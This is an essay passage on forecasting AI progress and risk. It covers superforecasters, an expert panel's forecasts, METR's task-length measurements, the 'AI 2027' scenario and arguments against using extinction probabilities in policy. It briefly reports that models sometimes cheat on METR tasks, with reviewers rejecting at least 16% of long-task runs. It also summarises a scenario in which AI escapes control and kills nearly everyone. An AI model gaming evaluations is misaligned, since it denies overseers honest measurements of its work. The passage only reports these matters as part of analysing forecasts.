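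The project won, and Tetlock credits picking good forecasters, training them, helping teams work well, and combining the forecasts cleverly. The best forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, tended to do well on a test of abstract pattern recognition. They also treated their beliefs as hypotheses to test, and they could tell a 55% chance from a 45% one. The worst forecasters mostly gave answers near 0%, 50% or 100%. Training had to warn people about underconfidence as well as overconfidence, because those warned only about overconfidence became too timid. In the best teams, people could disagree without making each other defensive.

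To combine the forecasts, the project's statisticians gave extra weight to recent ones and to people with good records, then often moved the result further from 50%. Tetlock explains this with the example of a CIA director whose five advisers each put a 70% chance on Osama bin Laden being in a certain compound. If all five have read the same report, the director learns little more from five than from one and should stay near 70%. If they began at even odds and each saw entirely separate evidence, their five opinions together would justify almost 99%. Real advisers are somewhere in between. The statisticians estimated the correction from past forecasts and turned 70% into roughly 85%, which is what two fully independent advisers would justify. Tetlock admits that the method did "occasionally crash and burn".

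Some people told Tetlock that such events were unique and that nobody could give them probabilities. He replied that people who believed this never tried, and so never improved, while those who persisted often became superforecasters. The tournament supports his view for political events, which differ in their details but resemble one another. Many rulers have faced civil wars, for example, and many countries have had debt crises. The tournament is weaker evidence about AI that surpasses people, because nothing in it resembled that.

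### What an expert panel expects from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose *About FRI* lists Tetlock as chief scientist, applies these methods to AI. It began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and launched the panel publicly that November. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison.

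The panel gets a new set of questions each month, and the institute plans to continue until 2028. Members give probabilities, or a range of values if the question is about a date or a quantity, and explain their reasoning. For many questions, they must assume either rapid or slow AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains only a capable assistant.

Even careful question-writers can confuse their readers. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030. It had actually asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out that these are different things, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

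In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale that ranks technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 or lower. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, though they had been more sceptical nine months earlier. Among people who answered both surveys, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

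The experts disagree much more than these averages suggest. In the 2025 surveys, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of American sales of newly approved medicines in 2040. The top quarter of experts said 50% and the bottom quarter 10%. Profession explains little of this disagreement. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question, and found significant differences in 7.8% of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

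Individual experts are also very unsure. The median expert who assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100 gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

Several of the 2026 forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If progress is rapid, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040. But *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also from the institute, reports that most groups expect average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 out of 10, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advances.

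People will be able to check these numbers against data that the FBI and the polling company Gallup publish, but only for the scenario that happens. If progress is rapid, nobody will find out whether $46 billion was a good forecast for slow progress, so nobody can score the experts' estimate of the difference AI makes.

Readers can also compare the panel's forecasts with the claims of company heads. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The panel's median forecast that year was that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% that past trends implied. Someone designing a retraining programme would plan very differently depending on which of these she believed, and by 2030 she will know which was closer.

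### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and machines. De Neufville noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, while the contest was still running. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part, because the contest has only about fifty questions a season, on matters such as elections in Nepal. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, compares such results to exhibition matches.

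Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a stricter comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the ten best, losing by about 12 points.

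AI forecasters can do a great deal of research quickly. For one Metaculus Cup question, the system de Neufville works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He thinks fast research matters more than he once believed, because people often rely on judgment when proper analysis would take too long.

Several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters by July 2026 on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating how they would do now. Some of the test's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found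 that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. An AI system can therefore match the superforecasters on those questions by staying close to the market price, but there may be no good market price to copy for AI's effects in 2040.

Policy decisions about AI depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments restrict AI development. Alexander reports that around November 2025 the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead, because governments might restrict AI only after something alarming has happened. Catastrophe could then be more likely in cases with restrictions, even if the restrictions reduce the risk. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems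 can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

### From months to decades

The evidence that some people and machines are skilled forecasters comes mostly from questions that resolve within months. Over such a short time, most things stay as they are. Governments usually survive and wars usually continue, so a forecaster can do well by starting from the present situation and adjusting a little. Over decades, small changes accumulate and new causes appear, so a person who is excellent at forecasting months ahead might be no better than anyone else at forecasting decades ahead.

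Feedback on long-range forecasts is also much slower. A Metaculus Cup player gets about fifty scores in a season, while someone who forecasts AI's effects ten years ahead has to wait until 2036 for the first one. Even a large set of long-range forecasts may provide less evidence of skill than it seems to. Questions about elections in Nepal and the Pope's travels have little to do with each other, but the answers to twenty questions about AI in 2040 would mostly depend on how fast AI progresses. Someone who guessed the pace correctly could get nearly all of them right, which would show little more skill than getting one right.

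The only direct comparison so far of short-range accuracy with long-run forecasts gives little help in choosing whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. Nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right, so short-range skill may still be useful for forecasting over decades.

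Supporters of forecasting can fairly reply that nobody else has a proven record of predicting decades ahead either. If events a forecaster gives a 70% chance have happened about 70% of the time, over hundreds of questions, she is less likely to misjudge her own accuracy than a commentator who has never tracked his predictions. That is a reason to listen to her first, but not to trust her 5% forecast for the year 2100 as much as her 5% forecast for next month.

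### Questions that resolve too late

Many forecasters won't live to see whether their predictions about 2100 were right, so researchers have looked for ways to reward them sooner. One is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock favoured in their 2022 paper on existential risk. Organisers put skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pay the members of each for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster thinks the others are well informed and trying to be accurate, her best guess of their answer should be close to her best guess of the truth. She therefore has a reason to work hard on a question that nobody can settle for 75 years.

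This method has a weakness, which is that it rewards agreement. A forecaster who has found a good reason to put a risk at 20%, but expects the other group to miss it and say 5%, will earn more by answering 5%. The method can draw out what skilled forecasters collectively believe, but it can't correct an error that they share. LEAP's question on AGI has a milder version of this problem. The panel's own members will settle the question by agreeing that AGI exists, but they will at least have seen the AI systems before they decide.

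The other approach is to ask about near-term indicators, events that will resolve soon and whose outcome should change the long-run forecast. The panel's medians for a catastrophe by 2100, 10% if AI progress is rapid by 2030 and 2% if it is slow, can serve as an example. Suppose one forecaster holds both views, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and, to keep things simple, ignores anything in between. Her overall estimate is

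0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The pace of progress is a useful indicator for her because by 2030 it will have moved her estimate either up to 10% or down to 2%. A question is not worth asking if either answer would leave her estimate at about 4%, even if it is easy to score. A worried forecaster and a sceptical one can also use indicators, by finding an event that would bring their estimates closer together and watching for it.

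But an indicator tests only the near-term part of her forecast. If progress turns out to be rapid, she can be scored on the 25% she gave it, but the 10% that follows from it will still be untested.

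## The view that measured trends show where AI is going

The expert panel's estimates for 2100 depended heavily on how fast AI progresses by 2030. Some forecasters think measurements are a better guide to that pace than a panel's judgment. They use trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast some quantity has grown and projecting that growth forward.

One measured trend is the growth of training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of training them had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Compute is fairly easy to forecast because companies plan their data centres years ahead, but it doesn't measure what a model can do.

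Forecasters therefore track test scores too. A single test is useful for only a few years, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have no tests in common. Unlike a point on that scale, task length has an everyday meaning, which helps explain why it has become the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

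### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which amounts to

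P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. Anyone who quotes a horizon should therefore give its success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

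A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean an AI can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR compares the AI with someone new to the project and uses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks.

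The horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an expanded test that METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

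The longest horizons are also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Models also sometimes cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the software had scored as successes.

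The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

### What the doubling time does to a forecast

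If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. METR's first estimate of *d*, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months, but the doubling time for recent models has been closer to four. In the table, the starting task takes 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Task length after three years |
|---|---|---|
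| 7 months | 35 times | 1,400 hours, or about 8 months of work |
| 4 months | 512 times | 20,500 hours, or about 10 years of work |
| 3.6 months | 1,024 times | 41,000 hours, or about 20 years of work |

At the slowest rate, AI in three years could do a project that now takes one person most of a year, and at the fastest, one that now takes a team of twenty a year. Even shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6, a difference too small to notice on most charts, doubles the size of the project AI could do by then.

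An error in today's horizon matters much less. If the true figure is 2.3 times lower than METR's, the difference is 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, everything in the forecast happens about five months later.

The choice of tasks can change the estimated doubling time. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its test and dropped some flawed ones (METR 2026). Its estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196. Doubling every 165 days gives about 100-fold growth over three years, while doubling every 131 days gives about 330-fold.

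### From task length to "AI 2027"

The best-known attempt to forecast AI's effects from these trends is "AI 2027". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, published this scenario in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from measured quantities. They expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. They noted that the doubling time for the length of tasks AI could complete had fallen from seven months to four, and thought it would probably keep falling because an agent that can complete a one-year project needs few extra skills to complete a two-year one.

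In one version of their model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, an endless series of them takes

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*

If the first doubling takes four months, the model's task length becomes infinite after 40 months. With steady four-month doublings, it would grow about 1,000-fold over the same period. METR had tried a curve that also reaches infinity at a finite date, but ordinary exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. So the model's faster-than-exponential growth rested more on an argument about skills than on the measurements.

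The next assumption is that AI speeds up AI research. OpenBrain uses each model to help build its successor, which then helps even more.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI solves 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
| January 2027 | AI triples the pace of that progress |
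| March 2027 | AI surpasses the best human programmers, and the pace is four times normal |
| September 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers, and the pace is 50 times normal |
| December 2027 | AI is far better than people at every cognitive task |

The story then has two endings. In one, the United States and China race each other, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and people keep control. Trends in compute and task length can't show which ending is more likely, because that depends on the AI systems' goals and what governments do.

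Early progress was somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. In August 2025, readers of the forum LessWrong compared the predictions with GPT-5's results in a thread on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The best SWE-bench score had risen from about 64% to 75% since the scenario came out, roughly half the predicted rise. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, whereas the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of the year. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's group graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantities it had forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of its less numerical predictions were on schedule.

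The group has revised its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and some of his co-authors expected it later. At the end of 2025, the group adopted a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one. The following April, it moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing so fast. Two revisions this large within four months are consistent with forecasting from doubling times, since a little new data can change the date a lot.

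Whether AI is now ahead of or behind the scenario depends on which prediction one checks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI is several months ahead. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz relies mainly on METR's investigation inside Anthropic. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks AI is far behind, because it handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario predicted.

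### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

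The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR's possible explanations for that lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' are.

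METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

These findings support the central assumption of "AI 2027". The scenario's multipliers apply only to better algorithms, while METR estimated the pace of progress as a whole, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose half of all progress normally comes from algorithms and half from extra computing. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, it has raised the overall pace from 1 to 1.8, so algorithms must be improving 2.6 times as fast as normal. "AI 2027" put this multiplier at 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so on these assumptions Anthropic is slightly ahead of the scenario.

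Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

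METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small pilot experiment. Researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, so the gain may be smaller in research where people first have to decide what is worth trying.

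### When the trend bends

A forecaster who sees a trend speed up has to decide whether to extend the old rate, the new rate or the acceleration. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of task length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. People who extended the long-run trend underestimated progress each time.

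Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, knew about that mistake but still didn't correct for it enough. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 because progress might have sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she soon called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the best model had reached about 40 hours, her 80th percentile.

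The data from Anthropic fit more than one forecast. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Such a jump might never recur. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading because they continue the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

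The choice of trend makes a large difference within a few years. The recent trend is about 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Over three years, the earlier trend would add about 46 points and the recent one about 87. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, even 87 will be too low. About one year of data is too little to show which of these is right, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up allows for outcomes that differ almost as much.

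The scale may also be misleading. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so a bend in a trend line may come from the scale rather than from a change in AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example of uneven steps after reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from models passing through this range. This can't explain the latest growth, because the best models are far past 30 minutes, where the relationship between task length and difficulty is nearly regular.

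### Running out of inputs

Any exponential trend ends when something it needs runs out. If a training run costs $1 billion today and costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, one will cost $80 billion in five years and $6.3 trillion in ten. The ten-year figure is about a fifth of America's current annual economic output, so the trend will almost certainly slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

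Trend forecasters can reply that five years is long enough for most of what they predict, and that progress may not depend on spending alone. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and most forecasts of AI's effects cover much longer periods than a year. Research as a whole may also speed up less than the individual tasks that AI helps with. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that instant, they can get at most twice as much done until AI can take over the other half.

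Past data on a trend give little warning of when it will end. METR doesn't fit its data to an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the data show no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Researchers have studied how long such trends last in other technologies, which helps in judging how far to trust one.

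### Test scores and useful work

Naam argues that the tests measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating from test scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. For real work, the horizon is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

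Other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

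A defender of the trend can accept all this and say that AI is improving in the same way at real work, but is further behind. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so at the current rate, AI would do as well on messy work in a little over two years as it does on the tests today.

That reply works only if both horizons grow at the same rate, and Naam says they don't. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But he has only four months of data, and the 80% horizon is a fragile measure for real work, because if more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible, even a perfect system can't reach 80% success. Naam discusses this criticism and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Several more quarters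 of internal data from all three would show whether the gap is growing or is merely a delay.

There is some evidence that AI does eventually become more useful as its test scores improve. METR (2026) reported in February that early-2025 models slowed experienced software developers down and that later ones speed them up, though it could no longer measure the gain reliably with its original method.

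### From ability to adoption

Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how quickly people will use AI. Some critics think adoption will take decades, and they give this as one reason not to base policy on such forecasts. Trend forecasters answer that adoption can be measured too. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

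Some of that acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company had revenue of $10 billion and grew 3.5-fold a year, and another had $1 billion and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company had sped up. A forecaster who extends the combined trend has to assume that the faster company can keep growing tenfold a year after it becomes the larger one. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be a poor guide to how much AI changes their work.

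"AI 2027" depends less on the adoption of AI than most forecasts do. The acceleration it describes requires only one AI company to use its own models for research, which Anthropic already does. Slow adoption by hospitals, courts and factories would delay the effects on jobs and economic growth that many other forecasts are about, but it wouldn't delay the scenario's superintelligence.

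## The view that AI risk probabilities should not guide policy

Measured trends may help people forecast when AI will surpass humans, but they don't provide a probability that it will then wipe humans out. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a good enough basis for such a probability and that governments shouldn't rely on one. Jensen Huang made a blunter version of this argument when he complained that Hinton's 10% was unscientific.

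Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is political as well as scientific. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state needs reasons that reasonable people can accept before it restricts anyone's freedom. A company may act on a forecaster's hunch, but a government that bans the open release of AI models takes an option away from everyone who would have used them, and it owes those people an explanation.

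A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, or by deriving it from a theory of how the event would come about. If she can do neither, she can only cite her record and ask people to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify a probability of extinction by AI.

### Past cases

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because they have data on many similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but insurers can accept that margin. Political events are harder to forecast. No country had ever left the eurozone when Greece seemed likely to leave in 2015, but Tetlock argued that forecasters could still compare the case to past failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements.

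People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction by AI from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these show nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems people fear.

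Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that many serious dangers lack a clear reference class. She cites James Acton, a scholar of nuclear policy, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting an American presidential election from the results before 1804, but thought people should try anyway. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. On February 9, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

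Those forecasters did well, but they had precedents, since Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014. Nuclear war is a closer comparison. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* notes that two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Their argument shows that probabilities of extinction by AI deserve less trust than probabilities of nuclear war, but it doesn't establish how reliable a probability must be for a government to use it.

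### Theory

Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will devastate the Earth, although nobody has ever recorded such an impact. They use observations of thousands of small impacts to calculate how much rarer larger ones are, and data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk can't be calculated the way asteroid risk can, because the unknowns concern technology and government instead of a physical system. Some researchers have tried to estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computing as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of AGI.

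One reply is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and got 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, though he warned that such averages mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two independent things to go wrong, and a modeller thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. There is then a one-in-four chance that the risk is 81%, an even chance that it is 0.9%, and a one-in-four chance that it is 0.01%. The average is 21% but the median is 0.9%, so one person could report "about 20%" and another "probably below 1%" from the same model.

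To work out the expected loss, a government should use the average, which depends almost entirely on how likely the worst case is. The model shows only how the modeller's guesses combine and doesn't supply this probability, so it does not meet the demand for a theory.

### Judgment and track records

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, with a quarter of the experts at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers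 run faster.

Short-range accuracy doesn't help governments decide which of these people to trust on long-run risk, because in that tournament it had almost no correlation with their long-run estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring methods barely detect people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Each forecaster faces different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Organisers would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. The 1% floor changes only one forecast in a hundred, by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other events hides the difference.

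Organisers can make the test much easier, though, by giving both forecasters the same questions and asking only about events with true probabilities below 1%. About a thousand questions are then enough on the logarithmic score. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, it is fair to conclude that she sets her probabilities too high. A tournament can therefore catch people who habitually exaggerate rare risks, but it tests them only on risks other than AI. Someone who is well calibrated on rare floods and bank failures could still be far too worried about AI, or not worried enough.

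Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most forecasters are too worried, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear for humanity's survival are more likely to take up forecasting. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) similarly suggests that the surveys the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* may have included too many people who already expected a technological singularity. Such selection probably does raise the average estimates. But forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, so lowering their estimates of the danger wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor leave possible underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for deciding when a government may act, but it isn't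 evidence that the risk is lower.

Hickman argues that probabilities are useful even if nobody can verify them, because they make people say exactly what they believe. Her own example shows this, perhaps unintentionally. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only called extinction "very unlikely".

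Narayanan and Kapoor also find it hard to avoid numbers. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%. They also welcome forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, because people can check these soon enough to learn which forecasters are accurate.

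### Popper on the growth of knowledge

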